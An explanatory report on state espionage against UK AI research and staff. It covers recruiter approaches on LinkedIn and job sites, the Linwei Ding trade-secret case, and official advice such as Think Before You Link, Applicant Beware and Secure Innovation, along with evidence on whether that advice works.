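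The researchers judged that UK AI research is a high-priority target for hostile states. They considered China, Russia, North Korea and Iran the greatest threats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*. Hostile states might want the sensitive datasets used to train models, which can reveal something about a country's defence planning. They might also reverse-engineer a new technique. Even protective research could help them, since they could steal a tool for detecting AI misuse and study how to evade it.

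Much of the study examined why universities are exposed. Academics are under pressure to publish their data and code, and journals often reject papers without them. Researchers also share early ideas informally, when harmful uses are still hard to foresee. Government advice on research security comes from many departments and is not binding, so academics have little incentive to spend time on it, and awareness of the threat varies widely.

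One finding comes close to the recruitment MI5 describes. Academics short of money may accept funding from dubious sources, or leave for better-paid jobs at organisations that then exploit their expertise. Some of these organisations may have links to hostile states. A disguised recruiter who offers a few hundred dollars for a report would appeal to the same need. But a university researcher can take a job with a state-linked organisation openly, without any fake profile being involved.

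The researchers made 13 recommendations to government and universities. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) listed several of them:

- The science department, with NPSA support, should give regular guidance on which foreign institutions are high-risk partners.
- The government should expand the team that advises academics on international collaborations.
- UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, should offer grants for security work.
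- Universities should have to train new staff and research students in security before they can receive grants.

The researchers also wanted universities to assess the risks of AI research before publication and to use a central repository to share their checks on potential partners. TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research* noted a proposal for a classified mapping exercise. These measures mostly deal with partnerships, funding and publication, and would do less about a recruiter who writes privately to a researcher at home.

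The study helps to explain why an approach to a British AI academic might work. It does not supply the missing count of approaches.

### Is there a documented approach to a UK AI worker?

No online approach to someone working in AI in the UK seems to be publicly documented. The closest British example is the aviation expert McCallum described in his 2022 address.

The scarcity of public cases is weak evidence that such approaches are rare. MI5 seldom publishes individual cases, and companies have little reason to reveal that a spy contacted their staff. A December 2025 commentary for RUSI found that public reporting of security incidents in research remains limited because both the government and universities consider them sensitive. The Turing researchers asked the government for more case studies of threats it had intercepted or disrupted.

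*State Threats and Universities* (2025), from Coventry University's Protective Security Lab, drew on interviews with UK universities about actual incidents and near misses. The RUSI commentary called such work valuable but expressed doubt that anonymous cases would persuade most academics. Anonymity also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often AI researchers were involved.

### The Linwei Ding case

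The best-known recent theft of AI secrets happened in the United States, and the courts have since narrowed the case considerably. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models.

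In June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer at a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up another company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, and wrote that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing power.

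In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage, the first such convictions to involve AI, and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quoted him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

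On 1 September, Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison; the maximum was ten years for each remaining count. Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* reported that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

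The Ding case is good evidence of demand for AI secrets. Ding thought Google's designs would attract investors to a Chinese start-up, and he took a considerable risk to copy them. The case is much weaker evidence about online espionage, because prosecutors described no fake recruiter or cover company and Ding was pursuing his own business.

It is also uncertain how much Google lost. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quoted Ding's lawyer telling the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Stealing a trade secret is a crime even if the thief never uses it. The damage was much clearer in a case that Lewis Silkin described and that British security guidance uses as a warning. A US semiconductor company lost $1 billion in shareholder value and about 700 jobs because an employee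 was recruited to steal its source code and other secrets.

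## What does the official advice ask people to do, and does it work?

The official advice is to check who is behind an approach, tell someone at work about it, and cut contact if it seems suspicious. Enough people have followed it to give MI5 useful leads. There is much less evidence on whether it stops people from replying to spies.

### Think Before You Link

Dominic Fortescue, then the government's Chief Security Officer, launched Think Before You Link across the Civil Service in April 2021. CPNI's security and behavioural science specialists had designed the campaign, which reached more than 450,000 civil servants within weeks. CPNI also wanted to reach former officials, the general public and businesses with valuable intellectual property, so it briefed the national press and paid for LinkedIn adverts.

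The campaign has four steps, known as the four Rs:

- Recognise the profile: do you know this person, and does the account look genuine?
- Realise the threat: could the person want something from you that they haven't mentioned?
- Report the profile to your organisation's security manager.
- Remove the contact from your network.

For the first step, a shared contact is not enough to show that someone is genuine. Security Watchdog's *New app to help identify potential espionage* (2022) retells a government case study in which a civil servant with security clearances trusted someone from a supposed think tank because they had a contact in common. The person then sent messages offering consultancy work as a way to get sensitive information.

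The campaign covers AI workers more clearly than MI5's recent alerts do. CPNI listed two groups at risk: people who say online that they work for the government, and people in companies or universities with access to classified or commercially sensitive technology or research. An engineer whose profile names an AI company could easily belong to the second group, even with no contact with ministers.

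The app that followed in May 2022 taught the four steps in four modules, according to *LinkedIn, Think Before You Link*. Users earned a trophy and certificate for each course they completed. They could also upload a screenshot of a suspicious profile to the app's profile reviewer, which searched for other uses of the photograph. After the user answered some questions, the app rated the profile as high, medium or low risk. Security Watchdog said the app recommended reporting any profile rated above low risk. These reports went to the NPSA for investigation, according to *An app to keep the population secure online*, an account by the app's developer, 3 Sided Cube.

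The app was still free in early 2026 on Apple's App Store, which still listed CPNI as the developer. CPNI had updated it on 13 January. CPNI's description there mentions the lessons but not the profile reviewer, so new users may not find that tool.

### Applicant Beware

Think Before You Link is mainly about strangers who make contact first. The Record reported that by June 2026 recruiters were moving from direct messages to job adverts. Someone who answers an advert makes the first contact, so they receive no unexpected request that might make them suspicious.

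The NPSA's guidance *Applicant Beware* deals with this second kind of approach. It was published in October 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *Five Eyes warn of Chinese spies posing as job recruiters* (2026), and MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) directed job seekers to it. Neighbourhood Alert's *Applicant Beware* (2026), a notice to the public in Scotland, said the guidance tells people to learn to recognise suspicious adverts and recruiters, report concerns, and stop engaging if something looks wrong. The NPSA put the guidance in the section of its website on personal safety for "high-risk individuals", where an engineer seeking freelance work might never think to look.

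CSIS published a detailed list of warning signs in the Canadian edition of the Five Eyes bulletin. In a job advert, they include:

- a generic job description, or an "expert" role that needs little experience
- higher pay for non-public information
- an interest in the applicant's own network of contacts
- a company with little history, no physical address or broken links on its website
- payment in cryptocurrency, or from an account with no clear link to the company

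CSIS suggests checking a recruiter's profile for warning signs: a youthful photograph beside a senior job title, a very common name, and a generic consultancy as the employer. It advises applicants who are unsure to demand more information. If the company cannot give basic details and has little online presence, it may be fake.

Some of the warning signs fit policy analysts better than engineers. CSIS tells readers to look for adverts that mention "risk", "geopolitics", "defence" or "foreign affairs", but a spy trying to learn how an AI company trains its models would have no reason to use those words. The signs about payment, secrecy and the history of the company behind the advert would still apply.

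### The advice applied to one message

Suppose a machine-learning engineer at a British AI company receives this invented message on LinkedIn:

> I was very impressed by your work on training large models. I'm a senior partner at a research consultancy in Singapore, and a client of ours needs a leading expert to write a short paper on how AI companies plan their computing needs. The fee is £400, with a bonus for insights that aren't publicly available. We have one place and must fill it by Friday. Could we continue on WhatsApp?

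It resembles the offer of $300 articles and unlimited bonuses that ICIJ received, except that this one names a topic.

| What the engineer notices | Why it is a warning sign | Might a genuine recruiter do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger writes first and is full of praise | Flattery makes people less careful | Yes, very often |
| The message does not name the client | The engineer cannot tell who will read the paper | Yes, especially at first |
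| There is one place, and the deadline is Friday | Hurry discourages checking | Sometimes |
| The recruiter wants to use WhatsApp | LinkedIn can no longer see the conversation | Sometimes |
| There is a bonus for non-public insights | The engineer would probably have to disclose an employer's secrets | No reputable one should |

The first four signs would also fit many honest headhunters. The bonus is much stronger evidence, because a reputable firm would tell the engineer to leave out confidential information. GMAL's description of the app added another useful sign, a recruiter who is far more interested in the target's company than in whether the target suits the job. The invented recruiter, for example, asks nothing about the engineer's qualifications.

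The engineer could try to verify the firm. *How to spot a job scam and protect your search*, from the job site Welcome to the Jungle, recommends calling the number on a company's official website and asking for HR. This works well against a fraudster pretending to work for a real company, but badly against a cover company, whose own staff can answer the phone, or a real headhunter working for spies.

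The engineer can judge the work more easily than they can judge the recruiter. If a good answer would require the employer's unpublished plans, the engineer should refuse, whether the client is a spy, a competitor or an investor. The engineer should then take screenshots, report the message to the company's security team and remove the contact.

A more careful recruiter would leave out the bonus and could ask for a first paper based only on public sources. The engineer would then see only warning signs that honest headhunters also show, so one check at the start is not enough. The engineer would need to think again if the client asked for more detail or the money came from a stranger.

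### If someone has already sold a report

Someone who has already written for a suspicious client should stop and report it. The Five Eyes bulletin tells people to contact their organisation's security office. *Safeguarding Our Military Expertise* (2024), an earlier US bulletin about Chinese recruitment of military experts, asked people who had "already been recruited" to report it, as well as those still being targeted.

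It makes sense to keep the messages, the report and the payment records, since investigators may need all three to identify the client. Deleting them could also look like an attempt to hide something. The writer should not continue the conversation to gather more evidence.

In the 2022 address that MI5 published, McCallum promised that anything people reported would be "handled with discretion", but he did not promise immunity. Anyone who passed on confidential material should get legal advice quickly, and even someone who wrote only one harmless article has little to gain by waiting.

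The instruction to tell a security manager doesn't help freelancers or employees of start-ups without one. McCallum said in the same speech that organisations could contact CPNI's advisers through LinkedIn or the CPNI website. The app also let individuals report a profile without going through an employer.

### What employers can do

The campaign's briefing pack, which CPNI produced for senior managers, sets out a programme of about five months. An employer spends four to six weeks winning senior support, preparing materials and recording a baseline. The live campaign lasts 12 weeks, with staff briefings, messages from senior people, posters and wallet cards. Over the next four weeks, the employer counts the reports it received, surveys staff or runs focus groups, and reviews how well the reporting system worked. The pack also suggests adding the material to briefings for new joiners and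 leavers. Leavers may still know an employer's plans and be looking for paid work.

The reporting system probably matters more than the posters. Employees may worry that reporting a recruiter will reveal that they were thinking of leaving, or that they replied before they became suspicious. If managers punish them for either, others will not report approaches. *Specialised guidance*, the NPSA's index of its advice, recommends investigation and disciplinary practices that minimise disproportionate action. An AI company could tell staff that they can report any approach without explaining why they were talking to a recruiter, and discipline only people who knowingly gave secrets away.

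Smaller technology companies have a separate set of guidance called Secure Innovation. The NPSA wrote it with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and people in emerging technology. At their October 2023 summit, the Five Eyes security chiefs launched five principles based on it, which NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation* set out:

- Know the threats: understand how hostile states might try to get the company's technology.
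- Secure your environment: decide who is responsible for security risks and how to manage them.
- Secure your products: build in security from the start, and protect intellectual property.
- Secure your partnerships: manage the risks from investors, suppliers and collaborators.
- Secure your growth: prepare for the risks of entering new markets and hiring more people.

Only part of this advice concerns recruiters. An AI start-up that followed the principles would know which of its files and plans would do most damage in a rival's hands, and could limit access to them. An employee deceived by a false consultancy would then have less to sell. A Quick Start Guide is available for founders with little time, and the NPSA argues that early security makes a company more attractive to investors. Andrew Hampton, the head of New Zealand's NZSIS, similarly said that security makes products more valuable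 and easier to sell, according to the Hoover Institution transcript of the summit. Neither the NPSA nor Hampton gave figures to support these claims.

### Evidence that the advice works

The best official evidence is still the 100 or more intelligence leads that MI5 got from the app's users in its first two months, which show that some users noticed profiles investigators thought worth following up. MI5 did not say how many people had used the app, how many profiles they had reported or what came of the leads. The people who reported these profiles might have ignored them even without the app, so the number of leads is a poor guide to how many people the app protected.

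CPNI's figures from the 2021 launch measure publicity, but not whether anyone later refused a suspicious request. Visits to the campaign's website rose by 3,630% from a month earlier, people downloaded its videos more than 1,100 times on the day after the press coverage, and a short run of LinkedIn adverts got over 85,000 views.

A University of Portsmouth survey came closer to measuring behaviour. The criminologists Mark Button and David Shepherd surveyed 1,000 professionals in April 2022. The university's *New ‘Think Before you Link’ App will help businesses and the public* (2022) reported that 51% automatically accepted requests to connect, and 45% thought individuals were rarely targeted. When asked about the motives behind fake profiles, 80% thought of fraud but only 64% thought of economic espionage. Just over half could not name a state that posts such profiles.

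From these answers, the university estimated that 16.8 million LinkedIn users in the UK may have accepted requests from people they didn't know, including 1.6 million users in sensitive industries. A spy could easily reach a very large number of people this way. But most strangers on LinkedIn are harmless, and accepting a request is a much smaller step than writing a report for money.

The survey is better evidence that a campaign was needed than that the campaign worked. The researchers collected answers a year after the civil service launch, but with no earlier survey for comparison, we cannot tell whether the 51% would have been higher without the campaign. The survey also cannot measure the app's effect, because the app came out a month later. In early 2026, the iPhone version still had too few ratings for Apple to show an average. That may mean that few people use it, though people may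 also be unlikely to rate an app from a security agency.

An employer could run a better test by sending harmless fake requests to two similar groups of staff, only one of which has been trained. If the trained group accepted fewer requests and reported more, the training would probably be the reason. The before-and-after comparison in CPNI's pack is easier to run but harder to interpret, because reports might rise when staff become more alert or when spies send more messages.

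### What LinkedIn and the government have done

LinkedIn responded to the 2021 launch with a press statement that, in CPNI's words, "effectively endorsed the campaign". It also removed more than 86.5 million fake accounts in the first half of 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Recruitment fraud*. That figure is not directly comparable with the 11.6 million accounts it blocked in the first half of 2021, which included only those stopped at registration.

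*Know the signs of a job scam*, by the consumer group Which?, reports LinkedIn's claim that its technology blocked 90.5% of fake accounts in the second half of 2023 and that manual work stopped the other 9.5%. The two shares add up to 100% because they cover only the accounts LinkedIn caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

Even a perfect system for finding fake accounts would not catch a real headhunter who works for Chinese intelligence, because they can use their own name, photograph and company and would pass an identity check. To catch them, LinkedIn would have to judge what they were asking for, which it cannot see once the conversation moves to another app.

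In November 2025 the government promised to work more closely with networking sites to make them harder for foreign agents to use. Less than seven months later, The Record reported that the Five Eyes warning concerned thousands of adverts on job platforms. Recruiters evidently still found the sites useful. But this is too little evidence to judge the government's work, since some of the adverts may predate the promise and they were spread over several sites.

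### Does the advice make people distrust ordinary recruiters?

Headhunting depends on contacting strangers. The recruitment agency Meridian noted that direct contact from agencies had become the norm, but the first warning sign on its list was an unexpected message about a job. If engineers rejected every such message, they would miss real jobs, and AI companies would find it harder to hire.

The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 recruiter messages come from spies, and a checklist flags nine of those 10 but also a tenth of the genuine messages. It would flag 1,008 messages, of which 999 would be genuine. These numbers are invented, but most flagged messages will be genuine whenever spies are rare and their methods look normal.

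The sensible response to a warning sign is to ask a question. Asking who the client is takes a minute, and Welcome to the Jungle says that no genuine business will object to a phone call. Headhunters may have good reasons to keep a client's name private at first, but they can usually explain the job and how payment works. They have no good reason to ask for another company's secrets. If engineers refuse only requests like that, the advice should inconvenience honest recruiters very little.

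### Does it cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues?

Most of the warnings concern China, so people could easily start to treat Chinese colleagues as a risk. McCallum tried to prevent this in 2022 by saying that MI5 was talking about the Chinese Communist Party and parts of the Chinese state, "not talking about Chinese people". He also said that having almost 150,000 Chinese students in British universities was nearly always good for them and for the UK.

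Other officials have been less careful. At the 2023 summit David Vigneault, then the head of CSIS, said Western universities and research centres should keep attracting talent from China. But he also said China had passed laws to force "any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to support its intelligence service. Taken literally, this would make a British engineer with Chinese grandparents a potential agent. China's 2017 intelligence law places the duty on organisations and citizens, a much narrower group. Even for them, a legal duty is not evidence that any particular person has spied.

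Suspicion based on ethnicity would also be bad security. The recruiters in the Five Eyes bulletin claim to be outside China, and the man who offered ICIJ $300 an article called himself William Harrison. Anyone wary only of Chinese names would have trusted him. His WhatsApp details gave him away because they did not match his story, and such a mismatch would be equally suspicious in any recruiter.

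Employers can reduce the risk of unfairness by applying the same rules to everyone about who may see sensitive files, which outside work needs approval, and how to report an approach. Chinese staff may need a way to report approaches more than most, because a foreign state can pressure them through relatives at home. But they are unlikely to use it if they expect their employer to treat them as suspects.
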